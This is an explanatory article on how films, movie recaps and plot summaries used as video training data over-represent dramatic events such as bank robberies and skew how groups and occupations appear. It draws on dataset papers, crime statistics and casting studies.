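# Bias in video datasets built from fiction and plot summaries, and its effect on what AI models learn about social norms

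## Datasets built from films and recaps, and the warning about bank robberies

AI models that interpret or generate video learn from large collections of clips, most of which come with some text. Films and television series are a popular source because they show people talking, quarrelling and carrying out plans, and somebody has usually already written down what happens in them. But people in films and series rob banks, die violently and rescue one another far more often than people do in real life. Researchers who use this material therefore have to ask whether a model trained on it learns a distorted picture of how people behave and what they consider acceptable.

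In the ethics statement of *Multilingual Synopses of Movie Narratives*, Sun, Yu and Li (2024) warn that their dataset, M-SyMoN, may over-represent bank robberies, and that a model "may inadvertently infer that robbing a bank is part of the social norm". The dataset consists of movie recaps, short videos in which a narrator, usually a fan, retells a film or series over selected clips. They add that a model may also learn skewed links between certain groups of people and certain occupations or levels of social status. They suggest that these distortions could arise because films and series often put dramatic events ahead of faithful representation, or from the biases of the people who make the films and recaps and of particular cultures and periods. They intend the dataset for fundamental research, not real-world deployment.

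Sun, Yu and Li offer the bank robbery as a cautionary example, not a finding, and give no count of robberies. Their experiments measure how accurately a model matches clips to sentences, and their content analysis sorts whole films by country, genre, theme and similar categories. Friendship and family were popular themes in all the languages they covered, but a theme describes a whole film and doesn't show how many robberies it contains.

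### How a recap becomes training data

To build M-SyMoN, Sun, Yu and Li searched YouTube for channels using phrases such as "movie recap in" followed by the name of a language. They downloaded every video on those channels and its subtitles, then discarded videos that had no subtitles or were not summaries. That left 2,136 hours of video, made up of 13,166 videos in seven languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Hindi and Russian) that retell 5,960 films and television shows. Some of the subtitles came from speech recognition and had no punctuation, so the team trained a model to restore it. They then used the program TransNet V2 to split each video at the camera cuts, producing clips of about 2.4 seconds.

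For most of the material, the team then paired each clip with the words the narrator speaks while it plays. This is imprecise because narrators run ahead of the picture, fall behind it, or add comments that match nothing on screen, so a sentence about a robbery can easily end up attached to a shot of a parked car. The team therefore also hired professional annotators to go through 480 of the videos (101.5 hours) with the sound removed. For each sentence, the annotators marked where the matching stretch of video starts and ends, or noted that there was none. Compared with their annotations, pairing by time alone scored an average of only 30.1 out of 100 on a metric that combines how much of the video it assigns correctly with how well its time spans overlap with the annotators' spans.

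The team also removed videos that contained phrases from a list of offensive language. This filter checks only words, so it doesn't remove a video that narrates a bank robbery without using any of those phrases.

M-SyMoN grew out of SyMoN, an earlier dataset that Sun, Chao and colleagues collected in much the same way and described in *Synopses of Movie Narratives* (2022). SyMoN has 5,193 videos totalling 869 hours. The English part of M-SyMoN has the same counts, so it is presumably the same collection. SyMoN's videos cover 2,440 films and series, and 432 of these have more than one recap. The horror film *The Conjuring* has twelve, so anyone who counts events per video will count its hauntings up to twelve times. In M-SyMoN, 1,515 titles have several recaps. The weight each story gets therefore depends on what recap makers like to retell as well as what studios chose to film.

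In alignment, the main task on M-SyMoN, a model is given a series of clips and a series of sentences and must work out which clips each sentence describes. During training, the model turns every clip and sentence into a list of numbers, and it is rewarded for giving true pairs a high similarity score and mismatched pairs from the same video a low one. At test time, another algorithm uses these scores to find the best matching for the whole sequence. SyMoN also includes a retrieval task, in which a model must find the right clip for a piece of text or the reverse. None of these tasks requires a model to judge how common an event is in real life, but the training data contains some kinds of event much more often than others.

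Researchers have a practical reason to accept the skew. Sun, Yu and Li tested their models on YMS, an older and much smaller set of recaps that people had aligned by hand. Their best model assigned 45.3% of the video correctly, compared with 30.6% for the best earlier method in their comparison. They expect good alignment to also help text-to-video models, which generate video from a written description. If it does, recaps would influence much more than how models match clips to sentences.

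### Other datasets made from fiction

Fiction also reaches models in forms other than recaps. MovieNet consists of full films with annotations and scripts. Condensed Movies contains 7 to 11 key clips from each film, with a one-sentence description of each clip. The Large Scale Movie Description Challenge, or LSMDC, uses the audio description that narrators record for blind and partially sighted viewers. SF20K is a collection of short films, and WikiPlots contains story summaries from Wikipedia but no video. The sizes below for MovieNet, Condensed Movies and LSMDC come from a comparison by Sun, Chao and colleagues.

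| Form | Example | Size | Accompanying text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie recaps | M-SyMoN | 13,166 videos, 2,136 hours | A narrator's retelling |
| Full films | MovieNet | 1,100 films | Scripts and annotations |
| Key clips | Condensed Movies | 33,976 clips, 1,270 hours | One sentence per clip |
| Audio description | LSMDC | 128,085 clips from 200 films | Detailed description of the action |
| Short films | SF20K | 20,143 films, 3,582 hours | Subtitles, captions, machine-written synopses and questions |
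| Written plot summaries | WikiPlots | Text only | The summary itself |

Audio description records small gestures, such as a character lifting a hand, while a recap moves from one plot event to the next and leaves out more of the characters' everyday behavior. Two datasets made from the same film could therefore give a model quite different ideas of how people spend their time.

The most recent of these is SF20K, which Ghermi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Long Story Short*, assembled from amateur films on YouTube and Vimeo. They also list two collections from 2025 intended for testing models: InfiniBench, with 1,066 hours of films and television shows, and SeriesBench, with 1,072 samples from drama series. SF20K also has a training set, made up of questions and answers about the films. The team had GPT-4 write a synopsis of each film from its title, a one-sentence storyline, its subtitles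 and captions of its frames, then turn the synopses into 191,007 questions with answers. They used 100,000 of these to train a small video language model, which takes video as input and answers in words. Its accuracy on questions written by people rose from 31.7% to 35.6%.

GPT-4's instructions were to write questions about the characters and the plot. A film may spend several minutes on people eating breakfast, but if the breakfast doesn't affect the plot, the training questions will probably leave it out. So after filmmakers have selected dramatic events, whoever decides what a model should be able to answer can select for them again.

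Ghermi and colleagues also showed that language models can answer many questions about famous films without any video. They gave several models only a film's title and a question about it. Accuracy reached 79.2% on MovieQA, an older set of questions about commercial films, but never rose above 24.0% on the little-known short films. The models' training text probably included synopses, reviews and scripts of the commercial films. Leaving films out of a video dataset would therefore not remove film plots from a model built on a language model.

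### What other dataset papers warn about

The warning about bank robberies concerns which events appear in the data. Other teams have raised different concerns. Ghermi and colleagues, for example, note that their films come mainly from North America and Europe and are mostly in English, which could unbalance both the training and the testing of models.

*StoryBench* (Bugliarello, Moraldo and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for text-to-video models that uses clips of real life, not fiction. In the datasheet, a questionnaire about a dataset's contents and proper use, the team warns that the source videos might not contain a fair distribution of individuals or groups. They ask future dataset builders to reduce biases such as correlations between gender, race and jobs. Their ethics statement adds that English-language examples may reflect North American and Western European cultures. Neither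 passage mentions the events in the videos, yet 1,888 of the roughly 6,200 videos come from Oops, a collection of "fail" videos in which people do things by accident. The team valued these clips because failures are surprising.

These are all worries about representation bias, a mismatch between how often people, places or events occur in a dataset and how often they occur in the world that its users take it to describe. A collection of mostly English-language films has this bias if someone treats it as a record of how people live everywhere. Unlike the other warnings, the M-SyMoN warning by Sun, Yu and Li extends the worry to events, and then to norms.

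Zellers, Lu and colleagues (2021) had earlier raised a concern about crime coverage in news. In *MERLOT*, they trained a model on 6 million YouTube videos and reported that local broadcast news made up 30% of the data their filters selected. They write that local news, at least in the United States, gives a lot of time to crime and sometimes covers it in a racist and sensationalized way. Their topic model, a program that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, found several crime categories in the data. They also cite research that found a correlation between watching local news and holding explicit racialized beliefs about crime. They conclude that a model would likely learn the same racist patterns.

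Only part of this argument rests on evidence from the dataset. Zellers and colleagues found a large share of news in it, and crime among the topics. They inferred the effect on the model by analogy with human viewers, and did not test the model for the racist patterns they expected. The finding about viewers is itself a correlation, and people who already hold such beliefs may simply watch more local news. The team kept the news partly because their varied mixture worked better than instructional videos alone. With the number of videos held equal, the model trained on the mixture scored 6.5 percentage points higher on a test of common-sense questions about images. But the two sets of videos differed in much more than news, so we can't tell how much the news contributed.

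News producers and people who post videos online choose what is worth showing, as screenwriters do. *MERLOT Reserve* (2022), which describes a follow-up to the MERLOT model, connects this with reporting bias, the tendency of people to mention what is unusual or interesting and leave out what is obvious. Surveillance cameras mostly record nothing of note, but the recordings that people upload to YouTube are disproportionately the interesting ones, such as a car crashing into a house. The researchers suspected, but said they could not prove, that this would make their model poor at surveillance, where the task is to find one rare event in hours of footage. A dataset made only of real footage may therefore still misrepresent how often events happen. Fiction may add to the skew, because its makers can invent events as well as select them.

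These teams all say their data or models are for research. Zellers and colleagues cite the risk of social bias as one reason they don't advocate deployment. Such statements can guide people who download a dataset, but they do little to stop a company from searching YouTube for the same recap channels and building its own dataset.

### Frequency and acceptability

The word "norm" in the warning about bank robberies has two possible meanings. A descriptive norm is what people in a group commonly do, such as waiting in line at a bank. An injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. Bank customers, for example, disapprove of someone who pushes in. The two are easy to confuse because they usually agree, but they can differ. On some roads, most drivers exceed the speed limit even though many of them think it is wrong.

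A model that learns from recaps could therefore misjudge how often bank robberies happen. If a video language model with this fault receives footage of a man hurrying into a bank with a large bag, it might describe a robber where a human observer would see a customer. The skewed links between groups and occupations are the same kind of error, since they concern how often people of a certain group hold a certain job.

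Misjudging whether people accept bank robbery is a different mistake from misjudging how common it is. A model could know exactly how rare robberies are and still treat a plan to rob a bank as unremarkable. Someone who has watched a thousand heist films may badly overestimate the number of robberies and still condemn every one, not least because the films show alarms, frightened hostages and arrests. A film with charming thieves, on the other hand, might soften a viewer's judgement without changing the viewer's estimate of how common theft is. A model would infer that robbery is acceptable from its frequency only if it mistook what is common for what people approve of. Sun, Yu and Li do not say which of the two mistakes they had in mind.

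The distinction affects what counts as evidence. For frequency, the basic quantity is the over-representation ratio:

*over-representation ratio = the event's share in the dataset ÷ its share in a stated real-world reference*

The reference distribution might come from crime statistics or time-use surveys. As an invented example, suppose 20 of every 100 bank visits in a set of recaps are robberies, compared with 1 in 1,000,000 in real life. The ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.000001, or 200,000. A ratio of 1 would mean the recaps match real life, and a ratio below 1 would mean they show too little of something, as they probably do with brushing teeth. Both shares must use the same unit, in this case bank visits, so robberies per film cannot be divided by robberies per year.

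Even a ratio of 200,000 would only describe the dataset. To find out whether a model has learned the skew, researchers would have to ask it how often robberies happen. They would need separate questions about what people approve of to find out whether it treats robbery as acceptable. In both cases, they would also want to compare its answers with those of a similar model that had not trained on recaps, since a language model may have learned the same ideas from text.

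## How dramatic events come to dominate a plot summary

A bank robbery reaches a dataset such as M-SyMoN only after several groups of people have chosen it over more ordinary events. A writer puts it in a script, a studio pays for the film, and an audience watches it. Someone making a recap then keeps the robbery and cuts the breakfast before it, and a research team downloads that person's channel. Nobody in this process is trying to represent how often people rob banks, and each choice can widen the gap between the stories and everyday life. Researchers have collected a fair amount of data on recaps, less on scripts, and very little on how channels are chosen.

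### Why people tell the unusual

People favor the unusual in ordinary writing as well as in fiction. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) asked whether a program that gathers general knowledge from text can assume that what people mention often is common. They used Google's counts of word sequences in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, in which "murdered" occurs 2,843,529 times, "breathed" 725,034 times and "hugged" 610,040 times. A program that treated these counts as real-world frequencies would conclude that people murder nearly four times as often as they breathe. Similarly, "was late" occurs about fifteen times as often as "was on time".

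Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the mismatch. The first is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, a rule of conversation that speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more. Listeners already know that people breathe, so speakers have no reason to mention it. The second reason is interest. People pay attention to some topics regardless of how rare they are, and ignore some rare things because they don't matter. A scratch on the left arm may be less common than a pregnancy, but hardly anyone reports it. A murder is worth reporting for both reasons, since listeners could not have assumed it and they care about it.

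Word counts alone can't show how large the distortion is, because nobody knows how many hugs took place. For travel, though, Gordon and Van Durme could compare mentions with real figures. The last column gives the number of web mentions per crash.

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Miles traveled per crash | Web mentions of crashes | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
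| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

Per mile, a motorcycle was about 650 times as likely to crash as a plane, yet people wrote about plane crashes more than twice as often. The exact numbers in the last column mean little, since people also write about crashes in other years and countries, and a single plane crash can kill hundreds. But these complications would have to be enormous to explain a 2,700-fold difference between planes and motorcycles.

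Ordinary life leaves indirect traces in text. The sentence "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that programs could learn from such sentences. They expect reporting bias to differ between kinds of writing, including fiction, but they don't measure it there.

### What writers dramatize

Unlike someone telling an anecdote, a screenwriter can invent a murder as well as leave out the commute, the laundry and most of the sleep. In the largest recent study of the result, published in *JAMA Pediatrics*, Fotouhi, Tohidi and colleagues used software to search the dialogue of 166,534 English-language films from 1970 to 2020 for verbs such as "kill" and "murder". They found such verbs in 6.97% of the films, according to a university news article by Gardiner, *New Study Finds That Violent Language in Films Has Increased*. They counted only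 direct statements such as "She killed X", and left out questions, negations, passive phrases such as "He was killed", and verbs for shooting and stabbing.

Dolan (2025) reports in *The words in movies are shifting, and it's not good news* that forms of "kill" or "murder" rose 1.7-fold as a share of all verbs in movie dialogue over fifty years, and that the share also rose in films outside the crime genre. Brad Bushman, one of the researchers, told Dolan that "the world depicted in movies is far more violent than the actual world". This is very likely true, but the study doesn't establish it, because it compared films over time rather than with real life, and it counted words rather than violent acts. A character may say "I killed him" as a lie or a joke, while a wordless shooting adds nothing to the count.

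A rough comparison with real murders is still possible. The FBI estimates that there was one murder every 31.1 minutes in the United States in 2024, according to Police Magazine, or about 16,900 in the year. The agencies that sent in data cover more than 325 million people, or 95.6% of the population, according to CBS News in *Crime down in every category in 2024, FBI report says* (2025). That implies a total population of about 340 million and a murder rate of about 5 per 100,000 people per year.

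An invented but typical film might follow 20 characters for one month, or about 1.7 person-years (20 ÷ 12) in total. At the real American murder rate, only one such film in 12,000 would contain a murder. Even if just one in a hundred of the films with murderous dialogue showed an actual murder, and no other film did, that would be one film in about 1,400, or more than eight times the real rate. So the direction of the bias is hard to doubt, though its size depends heavily on how many people and how much time a film covers.

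Scripts may nevertheless be realistic in other ways. In *People accurately predict the transition probabilities between actions*, psychologists used 1,036 film scripts to estimate which everyday actions tend to follow which. They searched the dialogue for 235 common verbs and recorded which verbs appeared in the next 50 lines, giving more weight to those that appeared sooner. They considered scripts suitable because films usually show fairly natural sequences of actions. How often events happen and the order they happen in are separate things to learn, and drama distorts frequency more obviously than order. For example, a script can greatly exaggerate how often people rob banks and still correctly show that people eat after they cook.

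### Which films reach an audience

Studios turn down scripts they don't expect to sell, and audiences ignore many of the films studios make. Tohidi told Gardiner that studios compete for attention with whatever hooks viewers best, and that violence is the hook they exploit most consistently. Gardiner adds that violence appeals to younger audiences and raises profits. This is a plausible explanation of the trend in dialogue, but the team did not compare the scripts studios bought with those they rejected.

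Dolan describes research from 2013 that found that gun violence in top-grossing films had more than doubled since 1950. In films rated PG-13, which children can see in American cinemas, it had more than tripled since 1985. Bushman told 2 Minute Medicine, in *Dramatic rise of gun violence seen in PG-13 movies*, that the PG-13 films of 2011 and 2012 contained more gun violence than the R-rated films of the same period, which are meant for older viewers. These counts suggest that popularity favors violence, but to show this, researchers would have to compare hits with less successful films from the same years.

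Recap makers narrow the selection further by choosing which released films to retell. In M-SyMoN, Sun and colleagues found that they mostly chose films from 2017 to 2021, the end of the period in which talk of killing increased. A random sample of films since 1970 would probably contain less of it. Recap makers working in different languages mostly favored the same genres, although fantasy was more common in Hindi and Chinese. These findings are approximate because the team used ChatGPT to identify each film from the video's title, its description and the first five sentences of narration.

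### Which scenes a recap keeps

A plot summary is far shorter than a film, so its writer has to leave out most of what happens. In *Select and Summarize*, Saxena and Keller (2024) measured how much by matching the scripts of 100 films to their Wikipedia plot summaries. In their dataset, MENSA, the average script is about 42 times as long as the average summary. An algorithm proposed which scenes each summary sentence describes, and five trained annotators corrected its suggestions. The summaries mention 5,365 of the 16,208 scenes, or 33%. For the 15 films that three people annotated, all three chose at least one scene in common for 81.6% of the sentences, though their exact choices overlapped much less.

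In *An Interpretable Linguistically-Grounded Analysis of Scene Saliency in Movie Screenplays*, Bindal, Karan and colleagues (2026) used MENSA to study which scenes survive into plot summaries, but did not measure violence directly. The best predictors were where a scene falls in the film and how central it is to the network of characters who appear together, while its wording mattered less. Surviving scenes were also longer, at 356 words on average against 133, and used more abstract language, which the team connects with motives and conflict. Scenes with more exclamation marks, which may be a weak sign of excitement, were somewhat more likely to survive.

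People who summarize a film seem to keep what the plot depends on, whether or not it is violent. They usually include a robbery, because the chase, the arrest and the quarrel over the money all follow from it, and rarely mention someone depositing a check. Bindal and colleagues warn that a model trained on such choices could learn to rate physical conflict above quieter scenes in which characters develop, but they did not test whether their model does.

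If summaries keep 33% of a film's scenes overall, they can at most triple the share of scenes that show an event such as a robbery, and only by keeping every scene that shows it. Robberies' share of bank visits could grow much more, because summaries may drop nearly all the uneventful visits.

MENSA concerns Wikipedia summaries, not recaps. To see how closely recaps follow such summaries, Sun and colleagues estimated story coverage, the share of a film's Wikipedia plot sentences that have a match in the dataset's text, averaged over films. They paired each film with its summary in WikiPlots and used a language model to score how close each narrated sentence was in meaning to each plot sentence. An algorithm called dynamic time warping then searched for the best overall matching that kept both texts in order. It could skip a sentence in either text for a fixed penalty, which the team tuned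 on a few thousand sentences that people had matched by hand.

The team ran this with two measures of similarity. The stricter one estimates how likely it is that each sentence implies the other. The looser one represents each sentence as a vector and compares the vectors' directions.

| Dataset | Coverage, mutual implication | Coverage, sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|
| SyMoN (recaps) | 44.3% | 81.2% |
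| LSMDC (audio description) | 18.1% | 38.3% |
| Condensed Movies (key clips) | 10.6% | 28.7% |

Recaps have much higher coverage than the other datasets on both measures, but the absolute figures are uncertain. Switching from the stricter measure to the looser one almost doubles SyMoN's coverage. When the team tuned the algorithm on half as many SyMoN sentences, coverage under the stricter measure fell from 44.3% to 37.9%, while the figures for the other datasets hardly changed. The full set of hand-matched SyMoN sentences came from only eight recaps.

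Sun and colleagues consider high coverage a strength because they want models to learn whole stories. It is less desirable if a model is also supposed to learn how people normally behave, because a recap that follows the plot summary closely probably leaves out much of what the summary does, including most of the two-thirds of scenes that summaries don't mention.

Narrators also spend much more time on what characters want and feel. Sun and colleagues counted words related to intention and motivation, using the 200 words closest to each term in a model of word meanings. For emotion, they used an existing list of 11,387 words. They compared these counts with those for ActivityNet Captions, a set of plain descriptions of user-uploaded videos.

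| Words per thousand | SyMoN | Condensed Movies | LSMDC | ActivityNet Captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | 23.9 | 9.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Motivation | 1.58 | 1.41 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Emotion | 57.6 | 38.9 | 33.5 | 27.5 |

Narrators' own opinions don't explain the difference. Paid workers marked the commentary in a sample, and after the team removed it, the rate for intention words stayed at about 24 per thousand. The word lists are crude, since a word that a computer places near "intention" may not express an intention. But the same lists produced a rate nearly nine times as high in recaps as in captions of ordinary videos.

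A recap's text can be more violent than its pictures because narrators explain characters' intentions. In one of the team's examples, from *The Lord of the Rings*, the video shows hobbits climbing stairs while the narrator says that their guide plans to kill them. In another, from *The Silence of the Lambs*, a man gets off a plane, and the narrator says that the cannibal watching him is going to eat him, which the film only implies. Counting only the violence visible on screen would therefore understate how much violence a model trained on these recaps is exposed to.

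### Which channels a dataset builder downloads

Researchers make the last choice when they decide which videos to collect. Sun and colleagues downloaded whole YouTube channels, so their dataset reflects the kinds of films each channel covers. If a channel retells only horror films, all its subtitled videos can end up in the dataset, while a critic who discusses quiet family dramas under another label never appears in the search.

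YouTube may rank channels with sensational recaps higher because more people watch them, but Sun and colleagues could also have happened to find several channels that cover more comedies. They report no comparison between the channels they used and the ones they missed, so the size and direction of the effect of channel selection are unknown.

### Multiplying the choices for bank robbery

To put these choices together, we need to know how often bank robberies happen. The United States averaged more than 150 a month from 2019 to 2023, or about 1,800 a year, according to the security company Pinkerton, which cites the FBI. Pinkerton also reports more than 18,000 a year, but this contradicts its monthly average and is probably a mistake. The number appears to have been much higher in 2001, at 8,496, according to Erickson and Balzer's *Summary and Interpretation of Bank Crime Statistics, 2001*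 (2003).

Only film heists that are robberies belong in the comparison. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, explains that robbery means taking something from a person by force, threat or fear. Thieves who tunnel into an empty vault at night are committing burglary, so counting them as robbers will inflate the ratio.

Suppose that Americans visit bank branches 1.8 billion times a year, a little over five times each. This is an invented figure, chosen to give the same rate as in the earlier example, one robbery per million visits. The over-representation ratio for the dataset is then the share of its bank visits that are robberies, divided by one in a million. We can split it into one ratio for each choice:

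*dataset ÷ real life = (scripts ÷ real life) × (films watched ÷ scripts) × (recaps ÷ films watched) × (dataset ÷ recaps)*

Each name stands for the share of bank visits that are robberies at that point. The intermediate shares cancel out, so the equation is exact as long as the unit stays the same throughout. All the shares below are illustrative, including the real-life one, which divides the actual robbery count by the invented number of visits.

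| Where | Robberies per 100 bank visits | Ratio to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Real life | 0.0001 | |
| Scripts | 5 | 50,000 |
| Films people watch | 10 | 2 |
| Recaps | 25 | 2.5 |
| Dataset | 20 | 0.8 |

In the recap row, 100 of 1,000 bank visits in films are robberies. If recap makers keep 90 of the robberies and 270 of the 900 ordinary visits, the share of robberies rises from 10% to 25%, a ratio of 2.5. This ratio is also the rate at which they keep robberies (90%) divided by the rate at which they keep bank visits overall (36%). In the last row, the researchers happen to find channels that favor family films, which lowers the share slightly. The product is 50,000 × 2 × 2.5 × 0.8, or 200,000.

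Almost all of that overrepresentation comes from the scriptwriters. If robberies make up 5% of the bank visits in scripts, the later choices together can multiply that share by at most 20, because it can't exceed 100%. In this example, using full films instead of recaps would only halve the ratio, from 200,000 to 100,000. The invented shares could be wrong by a wide margin without changing this conclusion, because real robberies are so rare that even a modest share in scripts is far larger than the real share.

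### How the unit changes the answer

The same dataset can produce very different ratios depending on whether robberies are counted per bank visit or per person-year. Suppose that 100 recaps contain 10 bank visits, of which 2 are robberies, and that each story again follows 20 characters for a month, or about 167 person-years in total. Over that many person-years, real Americans would make about 880 bank visits and experience 0.00088 robberies, based on 1,800 robberies a year among 340 million people. The recaps therefore over-represent robbery by a factor of about 200,000 per bank visit, but about 2,300 per person-year.

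The two results differ because the recaps leave out nearly all ordinary banking. They show 10 visits where real people would make 880, so the few robberies account for a large part of what remains. The share of bank visits that are robberies is the better guide for a model interpreting footage of somebody walking into a bank, while robberies per person-year are more relevant for a model estimating how dangerous life is.

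A count per film depends on how much life a film is assumed to represent. If each film covers a month in the lives of 20 characters, the result is again 2,300. If the same events take place in a single day, it rises to about 69,000.

Even within a film, researchers must decide where one event ends and the next begins. In *Violence Depicted in Superhero-Based Films Stratified by Protagonist/Antagonist and Gender*, five viewers counted an extended fight as one act of violence, but counted each use of a lethal weapon and each death separately. By that rule, a bank robbery with three shots and two deaths would count as at least five acts of violence, but as one robbery in bank crime statistics.

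The ratio also depends on the reference year. Using the 2001 figure with the same number of bank visits lowers it from 200,000 to about 42,000. People probably visited branches more often in 2001, which would raise it again. Neither year is an obvious choice for a film set in the 1930s.

A model could learn the wrong idea of robberies even from a dataset with the right number of them, if most of the robbers on screen wore masks and fired guns. Pinkerton reports that the robber uses a demand note in 58% of American bank robberies, and that only 14% involve firearms. From 2019 to 2023, nine people died in roughly 9,000 robberies.

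## Who appears in fiction, in which jobs and from which countries

Filmmakers who stage a bank robbery choose who robs the bank, who works behind the counter and which country it happens in. These choices can produce skewed links between groups and occupations, which Sun and colleagues warned about in addition to the robberies. Sun and colleagues did not count the characters in their recaps, but other researchers count characters in popular American films every year. Those counts describe the films that recap makers choose from, and a recap may skew the cast further by dropping minor characters.

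### Who gets a speaking part

The Annenberg Inclusion Initiative at the University of Southern California studies the 100 top-grossing films of each year. Women and girls had 33.6% of the speaking roles in 2025, the same share as in 2024, according to TheWrap's *Only One-Third of Speaking Roles in 2025's Top Films Were Women*. The share has stayed near a third since 2007. It was higher in comedies (38.7%) than in action and adventure films (30.4%) or animation (28.6%), so a dataset's mix of genres affects how many women appear in it.

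In *It's a Man's (Celluloid) World*, Lauzen (2026) found 38% in the top films of the same year, the highest share since her counts began in 2002. She counted about 1,900 characters, whereas USC Annenberg counted 4,401 in the films of 2024, so Annenberg evidently includes many smaller parts.

The table compares these shares with population shares. UCLA's *Hollywood Diversity Report 2026* (2026) puts people of color at 45.2% of the US population, and UCLA's *Hollywood Diversity Report 2025* (2025) puts adults with a disability at 26% or more. The other population shares are round figures. The first three rows use Annenberg's counts, and the rest combine Lauzen's separate percentages for male and female characters. The last column is the over-representation ratio.

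| Group | Share of speaking roles, 2025 | Share of US population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and girls | 33.6% | about 50% | 0.67 |
| People of color | 41.5% | 45.2% | 0.92 |
| People with a disability | 2.8% | at least 26% (adults) | at most 0.11 |
| Latinos | 4.4% | about 20% | 0.22 |
| Women aged 60 or over | 1.7% | about 13% | 0.13 |
| Men aged 60 or over | 5.1% | about 11% | 0.46 |

People of color as a whole are represented at close to their share of the population, but Latinos are represented at less than a quarter of theirs. Representation also varies between films. TheWrap reports that 46 of the 100 films had no Hispanic or Latino characters and 30 had no Black characters. If recap makers favor those films, their recaps will be more skewed than the averages in the table.

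The gap is widest for disability, and it has barely changed. Disability Scoop's *Disability Representation In Movies Largely Stagnant* (2025) gives the same share, 2.4%, for 2015 and 2024. The table may exaggerate the gap, because many disabilities are invisible and a film may never mention them, but a model can't learn from a disability that the film doesn't reveal.

Who gets leading roles varies more from year to year. USC Annenberg Inclusion Initiative's *Hollywood Moves from Leading to Falling Behind on Gender Equality* reports that 39 of 100 films from 2025 had a girl or woman as a lead or co-lead, down from 55 in 2024. Four had a female lead aged 45 or over, while 24 had a white male lead of that age. Estimates for ethnicity differ. Annenberg found 34 films with a lead or co-lead from an underrepresented group, while UCLA's researchers found that people of color had 23.1% of lead roles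 in top cinema films, according to The Washington Times (2026). The two teams probably differ in which films they sample and whom they count as a lead.

Television comes much closer than cinema to parity between men and women. For *Boxed In*, Lauzen (2026) watched one randomly chosen episode of each series and found that women had 46% of the speaking roles on American broadcast networks in 2025–26. But only 5% of the women who spoke on broadcast and streaming programs were Latina. UCLA found that in films made for streaming services, women had 58.4% of the leads in 2025 but 42.7% of all roles. A dataset that mixes series with films, as M-SyMoN does, may have a smaller gender gap than the cinema figures imply and still contain very few Latinos.

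### Who has which job

Films give more information about men's jobs and women's marital status. In the films of 2025, Lauzen could identify a job for 75% of male speaking characters and 63% of female ones. The films showed 67% of the men at work, compared with 56% of the women. Marital status was known for 46% of the women and 35% of the men. A model trained on these films would have more evidence about men's jobs than women's, and more about women's marital status than men's.

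Lauzen also looked at major characters who lead a group or organization. Men made up 88% of the leaders of criminal groups, 88% of blue-collar leaders and 66% of white-collar leaders, but only half the leaders of social groups.

Lauzen doesn't report individual jobs, so her figures can't show which ones are too common on screen. The most likely candidates are police officers, lawyers, doctors and criminals, since crime and hospital stories depend on them, while office clerks and warehouse workers probably appear too rarely. Police officers and detectives hold about one in 200 American jobs, and Lauzen's films have about 19 speaking characters each. If casts mirrored the workforce, only about one film in ten would include a police officer with a speaking part. Most filmgoers have probably seen one in a far larger share of films.

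The largest study of jobs in fiction counts words instead of characters. Baruah, Somandepalli and Narayanan (2022), in *Representation of professions in entertainment media*, searched the English subtitles of about 136,000 films, television episodes and other titles from 1950 to 2017. They started from the US government's list of occupations and added everyday terms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, because people in films rarely use titles like "Registered Occupational Therapist". Another program then used the context to decide whether each word referred to a job, since a "cobbler" can also be a dessert. In a sample of 200 that the team checked by hand, 94% of the mentions the method accepted were correct, but it missed about 22% of the genuine ones.

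The search found 3.7 million mentions of professions. Mentions of scientists, computing jobs, and arts and sports grew over the decades, while those of construction, farming, factory and office work declined. The team also measured how favorably characters speak of each profession. Among mentions that expressed an opinion, more than four-fifths of those about singers, musicians and dancers were positive, while more than half of those about police were negative. Several groups of manual jobs ranked among the least favorably mentioned. A model could therefore learn an attitude toward a job as well as an impression of how common it is.

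Baruah and colleagues compared their counts with American employment figures for 1999 to 2017. In 14 of 22 occupational groups, the share of dialogue and the share of the workforce tended to rise and fall together. They moved clearly in opposite directions in two groups, healthcare practitioners and social service workers. This comparison concerns trends, so it can't show that films have too many lawyers. If lawyers always received ten times as many mentions as their share of the workforce would justify, the two trends would still match perfectly. The counts also include mentions of workers who never appear, such as when a character shouts for the police and no officer comes.

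Fiction can also be more diverse than the occupation it depicts. In the films Lauzen studied, women made up 40% of the clergy and spiritual leaders in major roles. The real share in the United States is probably much lower, because the Catholic Church, the country's largest denomination, doesn't ordain women, and the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant one, opposes women pastors. If so, a model that learned from these films would overestimate how many clergy are women. This example is weak because few films give a major role to a religious leader, so 40% could be as few as two characters out of five, and "spiritual leaders" may include figures who belong to no real church.

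### How text analysis finds stereotypes

Watching films is slow, so researchers who study thousands of them use software to search text about them. The simplest approach is to look at which words accompany male and female characters. *Analyzing Gender Stereotyping in Bollywood Movies* (Madaan, Mehta and colleagues, 2018) did this with the Wikipedia plots of about 4,000 Hindi-language films released from 1970 to 2017. WikiPlots contains the same kind of text, so the results are directly relevant to one sort of training data.

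The team looked up each actor's gender and used software to work out which character each pronoun referred to. They then used a parser, a program that analyzes sentence grammar, to pick out the verbs, adjectives and occupations attached to each character. In one plot, for example, the hero is an aspiring singer who works as a car salesman, and the heroine is somebody's daughter.

Plots mentioned men about 30 times on average and women about 15 times, and this ratio hardly changed in almost 50 years. Men tended to kill and shoot and were described as rich, while women tended to marry and love and were described as beautiful. Lawyers and doctors were mostly men, while women were prominent among teachers and students. Although 80% of the plots mentioned men more often than women, over half the posters featured an actress.

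Madaan and colleagues also trained a program on only 10% of their data to guess a character's gender from the surrounding words. It was right about 65% to 70% of the time, which they interpret as a sign of very strong bias. This is weaker evidence than the word lists, because 65% of the actors in their data were men, so a program that always guessed "male" could do about as well unless the team tested it on equal numbers of men and women.

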